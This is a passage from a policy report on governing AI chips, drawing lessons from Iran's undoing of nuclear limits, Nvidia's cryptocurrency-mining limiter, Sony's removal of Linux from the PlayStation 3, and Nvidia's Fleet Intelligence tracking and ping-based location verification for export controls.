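In September 2019 Iran dropped the limits on centrifuge research and began to reverse the physical changes. By mid-November it had taken advanced centrifuges out of storage and reinstalled two cascades of 164 machines each in the pilot plant, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the agreement. The models and numbers matched those the IAEA had seen go into Hall B. On 9 November Iran also started enriching uranium at Fordow, which the agreement had banned for 15 years. MTV Lebanon's *Iran launches nuclear enrichment at underground Fordow plant, IAEA confirms* reports that Tehran said it could quickly undo its breaches if Washington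 lifted the sanctions. FDD estimated that Iran's enrichment capacity was now 36 per cent above the permitted level. An Iranian spokesman told Press TV (2019), the state broadcaster, that capacity would soon be close to its level before the agreement, although he had an obvious interest in claiming a high capacity.

Iran could probably have moved faster. In November 2020, more than a year after Iran began reversing the physical changes, the IAEA (2020) found that the main Natanz plant was still running exactly 5,060 IR-1s, plus one new cascade of 174 centrifuges of a more advanced type. The government was trying to get sanctions relief, and small breaches that it could offer to reverse were useful for bargaining. The dates therefore show when Iran chose to break each limit, but they overstate how long the work took.

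On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments under the agreement. Inspectors could no longer check whether the stored centrifuges were still in storage. The IAEA's cameras stayed up under an understanding that was meant to help the agency fill the gap in its knowledge if Iran returned to its commitments (IAEA, 2022). In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* lists 27 cameras and a system that measured enrichment continuously.

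Three years later, the IAEA wrote in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could never reconstruct the record. Iran could have let the inspectors back in at any time, but they still could not have observed the production they had missed.

By June 2025 Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed, slightly more than before the agreement, and many were better models. It also had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agreement had allowed 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges to stay at Fordow on condition that they enriched nothing, but up to that many IR-1s were enriching uranium to 20 per cent there.

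### Storage, concrete and bombs

Storage achieves little once the owner stops cooperating, as the two cascades in the pilot plant show. The machines still worked, the pipework was in the same hall, and the engineers who had dismantled everything presumably knew how to put it back. Iran reinstalled the cascades within about six months of Rouhani's speech, and the work itself may have taken much less time.

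The Arak reactor, by contrast, never ran. In May 2025, more than nine years after workers had poured the concrete, the IAEA saw only minor construction there. Iran had postponed the reactor's expected commissioning from 2023 to 2025, with operation to begin in 2026. The attacks of June 2025 then hit the site.

The concrete is not the only explanation for the delay. The reactor was unfinished when Iran disabled the vessel, so it is not directly comparable to working centrifuges, and Iran may have cared more about enrichment. But the redesign seems to have outlasted the agreement. The original reactor would have used natural uranium, and in 2025, four years after dropping its commitments, Iran was still making low-enriched fuel for the redesigned version.

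Disabling a machine also leaves the room around it usable. By May 2025, centrifuges were again enriching uranium in line 1 of the pilot plant, presumably where the epoxy-filled cascade had stood. Iran did not need to clean out the old pipes if it could install new ones. Similarly, a government that disabled an owner's chips but left the building, power supply and staff in place would have removed only the part that the owner could buy again.

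Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not yet undone this damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites March 2026 testimony by the American intelligence chief that enrichment had not resumed. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

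Sixteen months without repairs suggests that destruction is much harder to undo than storage. But the threat of further bombing is part of the explanation, because a government that expects another attack has little reason to rebuild in the same place. The United States and Israel struck nuclear facilities again in a new war that began on 28 February 2026.

The bombing also ended the remaining inspections at those sites. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is. MIRI's draft treaty provides for chips to be destroyed under supervision, which would at least avoid this uncertainty.

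### Ending inspection by law

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, less than three weeks after the attacks began on 13 June, according to the agency's September report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Under the law, cooperation could resume only once Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

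Grossi insisted that Iran's underlying inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not be suspended under any circumstances, but this made little practical difference. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed new procedures in Cairo, and on 19 November the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors had visited many of the sites the attacks had spared. The next day Iran sent a letter declaring the Cairo agreement void. The chronology is in an IAEA report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

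As of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In the preceding quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. In September, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran maintained that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it militarily, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

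### Snapback

The Western governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement had foreseen that Iran might break it. They could threaten to restore UN sanctions, but Russia or China might veto the necessary resolution. The solution accompanied resolution 2231, in which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the agreement, and became known as snapback. It worked in three steps:

1. A party to the agreement notified the Security Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments.
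2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passed no such resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Ordinarily, a country that wanted sanctions would have needed the Security Council's approval. Under snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution. Russia and China still had their vetoes but could not use them to stop the sanctions from returning.

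The United States tried to use snapback, the automatic procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020. Most Security Council members objected that the United States had left the nuclear agreement and was no longer entitled to start the procedure. The United States replied that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Nearly all other governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted, so even an automatic procedure can fail if governments disagree about who may start it.

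In 2025 Britain, France and Germany were still parties to the deal, and their option to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October. In June Stricker (2025), an analyst at FDD, urged them to use it, noting that snapback would also restore the Security Council's demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment. The three countries gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, when nine were needed, so no member had to use a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed a week later, also with four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

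Russia, China and Iran called the move invalid. The Western governments treat the old resolutions as binding again. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they thank the IAEA for trying to verify compliance with the "relevant UN Security Council resolutions". The procedure took 30 days to restore rules that had been out of force for almost a decade, but it could restore only legal obligations. More than a year later, Iran had neither reopened its damaged sites nor accounted for its uranium.

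Snapback was designed to reimpose restrictions, but a chip treaty could use the same idea to end them. The restrictions would stay in force until a member formally complained of abuse, then lapse after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them. Unlike a fixed expiry date, this would not end the restrictions if nobody complained. But it would have the same weakness, because a government that merely wanted to resume the race could complain of abuse and then veto the renewal.

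### How far the comparison holds for chips

Storage is a worse deal for the owner of a chip than for the owner of a centrifuge. Iran's IR-1 was an old design even in 2015, and the machines were still useful ten years later. AI chips age much faster. Iran's two pilot cascades were out of use for about 3.8 years. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, as Sastry and colleagues estimate, it would grow over the same period by a factor of:

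2^(3.8 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.9 at the slower rate

2^(3.8 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.7 at the faster rate

If an owner got stored chips back after 3.8 years, a competitor could by then buy the same performance for roughly a third of the original price. The chips would work as well as when they went into storage, but they would have lost most of their commercial value. Storage can therefore do much of the economic damage of destruction, even when it is easy to reverse physically. Chips that stay in use under inspection avoid this problem because their owners can earn money from them in the meantime.

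A more serious difference is that the party escaping outside limits was Iran's own government, which controlled the centrifuges, guarded the buildings and employed the engineers. It could therefore free itself by refusing to cooperate. A country that hosted inspected data centres could do the same if a foreign inspector or an international council abused its powers, though it might face sanctions or bombing, as Iran did.

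Citizens whose own government abused the controls would be in a much weaker position than Iran was. A company can't pass a law suspending inspections. If its chips were in a hall guarded by the state, it couldn't reach them. If they were still in its own data centre, its employees could reconnect the cables in an afternoon, but the police could arrive that evening. Iran's experience shows that a state can undo physical controls imposed from outside, sometimes within months, but it is not evidence that private owners could undo controls imposed by their own state.

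## Two firmware restrictions on consumer hardware: Nvidia's mining limit and Sony's removal of Linux

Companies have already used software updates to add or lift restrictions on hardware they had sold to consumers. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they mined a particular cryptocurrency, and in 2022 it lifted the limit with a routine update. In 2010 Sony issued an update that stopped its PlayStation 3 game console from running Linux, a free operating system that some owners had bought the console to run. Each company made its decision alone and carried it out without physical access to the devices.

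### Slowing one kind of calculation

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to run many hash calculations, a process called mining. Graphics cards are good at this. In early 2021, a miner could earn about $15 a day with one RTX 3090, Nvidia's flagship card (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, which left fewer for gamers.

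Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021, a week before launching a cheaper card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm. If it found them, it would cut the hash rate, the number of hash calculations per second, by about half. In Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) said this would help gamers get the cards. Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners in the same post, so it also had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

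The limit took nothing away from existing owners, because the card it applied to was not yet on sale. Starting in May 2021, Nvidia extended it to the rest of the RTX 30 range except the RTX 3090, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*.

Nvidia made three components check one another because an owner could have edited out a limit that existed only in the driver. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes Nvidia's description of "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". The system relied on signature checks, like those that protect signed updates.

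The driver detected a type of calculation, whatever the owner was using it for. It also slowed down mining of Ethereum Classic, a much less valuable currency with a nearly identical algorithm, while miners of some other currencies could work at full speed. Regulators who wanted AI chips to detect forbidden computations would have a similar problem, because their rule might catch harmless work that resembles the target and miss harmful work that doesn't.

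### A driver that Nvidia could not recall

The limit held for less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia released driver 470.05 to software developers and people testing early versions of Windows, and journalists found that an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with it. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed the driver from its website.

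By then it was too late to stop the driver from spreading, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. It had no expiry date, and anyone who had downloaded it could share it.

The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks for mining still worked. But Nvidia had accidentally lifted its restriction on the affected computers and had no way to reimpose it on owners who kept the driver.

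Nvidia could restore the limit only on cards it had not yet sold. On 29 April it announced that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would need driver 466.27 or newer. (Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel, so 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number.) In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) guesses that Nvidia used a form of rollback protection, burning a fuse or two in each new chip to make it reject old firmware. The new firmware would then reject old drivers, and the new driver would enforce the limit. Nvidia did not label the revised cards differently, so buyers could not tell from the box which version was inside.

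If a government controlled AI chips through signed updates, one careless release like this could unlock every chip whose owner saved a copy, unless the chips already had a way to reject it. That protection would also make it harder for owners to escape an abusive restriction.

### Lifting the limit when it no longer mattered

Outsiders found other ways around the limit, and by 2022 they had mostly defeated it. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. About a month later, Nvidia's driver 522.25 for Windows removed the limit. A new Linux driver did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*.

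PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test with an RTX 3080 Ti. Because nobody could mine Ethereum any more, the magazine mined Ethereum Classic. The card managed 75 million hash calculations per second with an old driver and over 103 million with the new one:

103 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.37, or an increase of about 37 per cent

To remove the mining limit, Nvidia had to publish a free driver, as it regularly did anyway, and owners had to install it. Few physical restrictions could be removed with so little work and expense, since nobody had to ship, open or replace a card.

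The update did not make up for the income miners had lost, though. In March 2021 an RTX 3060 running at full speed could make around $5 a day, so a working limit cost a miner at least $2.50 a day. By October 2022 mining was far from profitable even at the restored speed. PC Gamer estimated that a card would need to perform about 600 million calculations per second, on 300 watts of power, to come close to breaking even.

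Nvidia didn't mention the removal of the mining limit in the driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Word spread after an owner measured the hash rate and posted the result on Reddit. The test was easy because the owner knew what to look for and how fast the card should be. A company could also impose a restriction without announcing it, and owners might take much longer to notice one that affected only rare calculations.

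Nvidia's removal of its mining limit is good evidence that a signed update can easily lift a restriction, but poor evidence that the key holder will choose to lift it. By the time Nvidia did so, outsiders had largely bypassed the limit, the activity it restricted had ended, and miners were no longer competing with gamers for Nvidia's cards. A government whose controls still worked and still benefited it would have more reason to keep them.

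### Sony's four days' notice

Sony did the opposite and removed a feature from consoles it had already sold. The PlayStation 3 launched in 2006 with Other OS, which let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. When Sony introduced a slimmer model without the feature in September 2009, it assured owners of the older consoles that theirs would keep it. Sony was still saying so only a few weeks before the removal, according to OSNews' *Sony Does 180* (2010).

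On 28 March 2010, Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) told owners that an update on 1 April would disable Other OS because of "security concerns". Owners who installed it would lose access to any data they had stored under Linux, so they had four days to make a backup. They could also refuse the update, but they would then lose:

- access to the PlayStation Network, including online play and chat;
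- any game or Blu-ray film that required version 3.21 or later;
- copyright-protected videos stored on a media server;
- all new features and improvements.

The second item meant that an owner who refused the update would lose more over time. On 1 April the owner could still play every existing game, but would miss each later game that required the update.

Owners who later sued Sony alleged that its real motive was to save money. The case never went to trial, so they did not have to prove this. Whatever its motive, Sony used its control over the network to get owners to give up the ability to run Linux.

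### Who could afford to refuse

The US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, was linking PlayStation 3s into a supercomputer. The consoles were a bargain because Sony sold them below cost and hoped to earn the money back on games. Milian (2010), in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*, reports that the laboratory began with 336 consoles and then ordered another 1,700.

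The laboratory planned to open the finished machine, the Condor Cluster, on 1 December 2010, eight months after Sony's update. Two Air Force articles give different counts of its consoles, with 1,716 in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) and 1,760 in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010). The machine cost about $2 million, compared with $50 million to $80 million for the cheapest comparable supercomputers. Its tasks included sharpening radar images and reconstructing pages of text that were missing a fifth or more of their characters.

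None of this required the PlayStation Network, so the Air Force didn't install the update. That protected the cluster only as long as its existing consoles kept working. New consoles would come with the new firmware, and the laboratory complained in Tom's Hardware's *Air Force Unhappy With Removal of Linux from PS3* that consoles it sent to Sony for repair came back unable to run Linux.

A miner with driver 470.05 was in an even better position than the Air Force. If the card was used only for mining, its owner had little use for later drivers, which mainly helped with games. A family that used its PlayStation for online games and occasionally for Linux was much worse off, because it would lose one or the other whether it accepted or refused the update.

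Owners of AI chips would vary in the same way. A laboratory running a finished model on an isolated machine might ignore updates for years, while a company that needed security patches and support for new software could not. Even the laboratory would have to buy chips with the new firmware within a few years. If its chips needed an operating licence tied to updates, it would have to accept them from the start.

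Regulators would have a reasonable argument for making updates hard to refuse, because owners who can turn down an abusive update can also turn down a legitimate one. But doing this to catch cheats would also remove other owners' defence against abusive updates. They would then have to rely on whatever checks apply to whoever signs the updates.

### Eight years to a settlement

PlayStation owners who felt cheated filed the first lawsuit 26 days after the update. Six more groups sued, and the court combined the cases.

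| Date | What happened | Time since the update |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2010 | First lawsuit | 26 days |
| 8 December 2011 | Judge dismisses the whole case | 1 year 8 months |
| 6 January 2014 | Appeal court revives part of it | 3 years 9 months |
| 31 January 2017 | Judge rejects a first settlement | 6 years 10 months |
| 8 June 2018 | Judge approves a second settlement | 8 years 2 months |
| 10 September 2018 | Last appeal ends | 8 years 5 months |

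The judges disagreed mainly about whether the owners had been free to refuse. The owners compared Sony to a carmaker that disables the battery in its hybrid cars after selling them. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preferred a different comparison in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011). In his version, the carmaker also ran an amusement park for its customers' cars, and one day began admitting only hybrids with disabled batteries. Owners who stayed away would still have a complete car. Sony had no duty to keep its network running, so in his view it could set conditions for using it. The decision may have been hard for people who valued both Linux and the network, he wrote, but "it was still a choice". He cited the example of the Air Force, which was still using its consoles as before.

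Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2014). They found it plausible that the owners could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since owners who refused the update would have lost access to the network. The owners could therefore pursue their claims of false advertising and unfair competition. The judges did not decide whether Sony had broken the law, and they marked their ruling as non-precedential.

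They also upheld the dismissal of several other claims. Sony's licence had warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality", which weakened the claim that it had promised to keep both features. The owners could not sue under the federal law against computer intrusion because they had installed the update voluntarily. An owner who installs an update under pressure may therefore lose one legal ground for objecting to it.

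The first settlement failed partly because payments were difficult to claim. Owners had to show proof of purchase and evidence that they had used Linux or suffered a loss. Tassin (2017), on the consumer website Top Class Actions, reports that only 11,300 people had applied, although Sony had sold 10 million of the consoles. The judge also objected to the lawyers' request for $2.25 million in fees, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Rejects Sony PlayStation 3 Settlement*.

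Under the second settlement, Sony paid $3.75 million without admitting wrongdoing. The terms are attached to the approval order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* of June 2018. The lawyers received $1.25 million for fees and costs, and the five lead plaintiffs $3,500 each:

$3,750,000 − $1,250,000 − 5 × $3,500 = $2,482,500

$2,482,500 ÷ 10 million consoles ≈ 25 cents per console

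Administrative costs reduced this further. Because most owners did not apply, those who did could expect more than 25 cents, up to $65. Several readers of Top Class Actions commented that they had received cheques for $10.07, though their comments are the only evidence for that figure.

The settlement offered owners money but did not restore Linux. It covered only people who had bought a console for personal or household use, which excluded the Air Force. The owners also gave up further claims about whether Sony's licence allowed it to remove features, so the courts never fully answered that question. By then the question had little practical importance for the PlayStation 3, because the ten-year life Sony had talked of for the console had ended in 2016.

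### A company's signature and a government's

Nvidia and Sony used the same technique, but Nvidia's restriction was undone easily and Sony's slowly, because only Nvidia wanted to undo its own. Nvidia no longer needed its limit and removed it within about a month of Ethereum's switch. Sony could presumably have restored Linux with another update, but it preferred to spend eight years in litigation. Nvidia's customers could not have forced it to remove the limit either, though many defeated the limit themselves.

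The stakes were small compared with those for AI chips. A console owner lost a feature that most people never used, and a miner lost some income. Both companies had competitors, so an angry customer could switch brands. The risk of losing customers didn't stop Sony from removing Linux, but that risk would hardly exist if every manufacturer had to build in the same controls.

The companies' reasons were also commercial. Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers and miners separately, and once mining collapsed it had nothing to gain from the limit. A government would be less likely to lose interest, and might want to restrict AI chips for decades, for good reasons or bad. It would probably also pay for much stronger security than Nvidia gave a consumer graphics card, so owners couldn't rely on outsiders to defeat its controls.

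Above all, neither company had a state's power to make owners accept its signed firmware. Sony could shut owners who kept the old firmware out of its network, but it could not fine or imprison them. A government could make refusing an update a crime. Voters and courts might restrain a government in ways they could not restrain Sony, but those restraints are weakest in the countries where the government is most likely to abuse such controls.

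## Nvidia's tracking software: from optional tool to requirement for foreign cloud providers

Sony and Nvidia restricted consumer devices for commercial reasons, and Nvidia's tracking software for AI chips, Fleet Intelligence, also began as a commercial product. It reports the condition, identity and location of the chips in a data centre. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to run it, to help American officials check that nobody had smuggled the chips to China.

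### A Chinese summons and an American bill

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's security. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that somebody could track the chips' users or disable the chips remotely.

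The regulator could point to a real debate in Washington. Two months earlier, eight members of the House of Representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). One of them, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had also told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans to put that idea into a separate bill in 2027.

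Nvidia answered in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer. Reber argued that hackers could exploit any switch for disabling chips remotely, and that a single weakness could shut down hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and data centres. He compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

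He also recalled the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system.

Reber approved of monitoring software that diagnosed faults and measured performance, as long as it ran "with the user's knowledge and consent". He also distinguished optional features that a user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone, from a switch that a manufacturer builds permanently into a chip. His position allowed for a tracking tool if customers agreed to it.

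### A dashboard that could also locate chips

Four months later Nvidia announced such a tool, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for companies with large numbers of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors it sells for both games and AI). A small program on each server, called the agent, would send measurements to a website that Nvidia hosts. Customers could use the measurements to save power, find overheating machines and replace failing parts. Nvidia stressed that the software was read-only and "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations".

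The post did not mention smuggling or export controls. It said that the dashboard could group machines by location, but not that Nvidia could check where they were. An Nvidia official told journalists that the software would estimate a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World, which also reported that Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately for months. According to a later report by the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

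In a statement quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia also repeated its assurance about kill switches, saying that no feature of its GPUs allowed "Nvidia or a remote actor" to disable them.

In May 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available, free of charge. Converge Digest lists what the agent reports:

- how heavily each chip and its memory are in use;
- power consumption and temperature;
- the state of the high-speed links between chips;
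- memory errors and other signs of failing hardware;
- whether the chip is running firmware that Nvidia has approved.

The last item relies on attestation, which an Nvidia server checks. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent works with three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, but that only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation within the service. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so an auditor checking one would presumably have to trust the owner's server more, even though the owner can alter it.

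An analyst with the usage figures for a whole data centre might be able to guess that a large training run was under way, because such a run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends a great deal of data between them. None of the measurements records the text a customer is processing or the model it is training, and Nvidia has not said that it uses the data to detect training runs. It has published the agent's code, so operators can check what data leaves their building, but they cannot check what happens to it afterwards.

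### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is of little use for locating AI chips, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an alternative in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, called a ping, and times the reply. The chip signs its reply so the server can verify that the right chip answered.

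Suppose that a cloud provider says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and an official checks it from a server in Singapore, about 300 km away. The reply arrives 8 milliseconds after the question left. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the message had to go there and back:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

300 km per millisecond × 8 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

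The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen about 2,600 km, so the chip can't be in either place. It might be in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City instead of Kuala Lumpur. Pings from other servers would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which would lower the limit to 800 km. But a cautious official would use the higher speed in case a smuggler had a faster radio link for part of the route.

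CSIS cites critics who say that owners could deceive such systems by using proxies, which pass messages on from another location, or by delaying replies. This is a good objection to a system that estimates a chip's exact position, because extra delays would shift the result. It is much weaker if the official only wants to know that a chip is not in China. Delaying a reply makes the chip seem further away, and a smuggler who has moved it to Shenzhen needs it to seem closer. A proxy in Singapore could reply faster than the chip, but it could sign the reply only if the smuggler had extracted the chip's private key.

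The chip's own speed matters too. If it needed 10 milliseconds to compute the signature, the reply from Kuala Lumpur would take 18 milliseconds, and the official could no longer exclude Shenzhen:

300 km per millisecond × 18 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 2,700 km

Nvidia might therefore need to update the firmware to make the checks faster, which CSIS puts at under $1 million.

A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one, because some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at the same time. Officials would accuse many honest owners if they treated every chip that failed to reply as stolen, but smugglers could easily avoid detection if missing replies were ignored. Someone would still have to visit the building to check whether the chips were there.

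### The requirement of 30 November 2026

The new rule applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence would let neoclouds "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia added that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person.

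CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering "some" overseas providers. Nvidia did not say when the rule would take effect or how auditors would verify a location, TecnoAndroid notes. Nvidia also did not explain what would happen to a provider that refused, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling it chips, but Nvidia has not publicly threatened this.

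The timing suggests political pressure. Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about how its advanced chips had reached China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the policy was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

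Earlier in November, the Commerce Department had also issued rules requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with an Asian hub in Malaysia, who worries that the rules might be "vilifying an entire region". But he welcomes Fleet Intelligence if promising to install it helps his customers get approval. Providers may therefore adopt the tool to please the Commerce Department even if Nvidia never punishes anyone for refusing.

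The announcement does not mention any ability for the software to slow or disable chips. No one has shown that Nvidia has broken its August 2025 promise that its chips contain no kill switch. The Chinese regulator was partly right, because a year later an American company was tracking chips abroad for the benefit of American officials, but the chips' owners install the tracking software themselves and can read its code.

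### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make tracking compulsory for every manufacturer. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location checks within 180 days. According to CSIS, officials would then study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to reduce a chip's performance, and could make these compulsory within two years. The draft excluded consumer devices and prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

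The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that the Commerce Department make sure, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion to countries such as China. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware, something physical, or regular audits of the building that houses the chips. The bill therefore allows a modest form of physical inspection as an alternative to tracking, but it would not require owners to move their chips into declared facilities.

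Pings are the hardest of these options to evade, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Infobae relays. They may also be the cheapest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reached that conclusion in September 2026, Infobae adds, without giving figures. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each:

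100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

For a system covering a million chips, even the higher figure would come to $12.50 per chip per year, compared with around $31,000 for an H100. A server can ping additional chips at almost no extra cost, while inspectors would have to visit every site. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, gives an even lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. The gap may depend on whether the scheme includes building new servers. A demonstration with H100s used existing Google Cloud servers.

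The chip industry has mostly argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In reply to a similar letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, said Nvidia had described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". It also complained of a Catch-22, because the trade associations wanted proof that tracking worked on a global scale before they would accept a law to introduce it.

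Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to what Foster told MIT Technology Review, the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. But less than three weeks later the company was requiring customers to run location software, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Tracking might still be difficult for older chips, isolated data centres or manufacturers with less experience of attestation.

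A more serious objection is that tracking could drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States also restricts what Nvidia may sell in China, so these sales are weak evidence of whether a data centre in Malaysia would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid being tracked. Still, the risk of losing customers is one of the few things that might discourage an American government from abusing the system.

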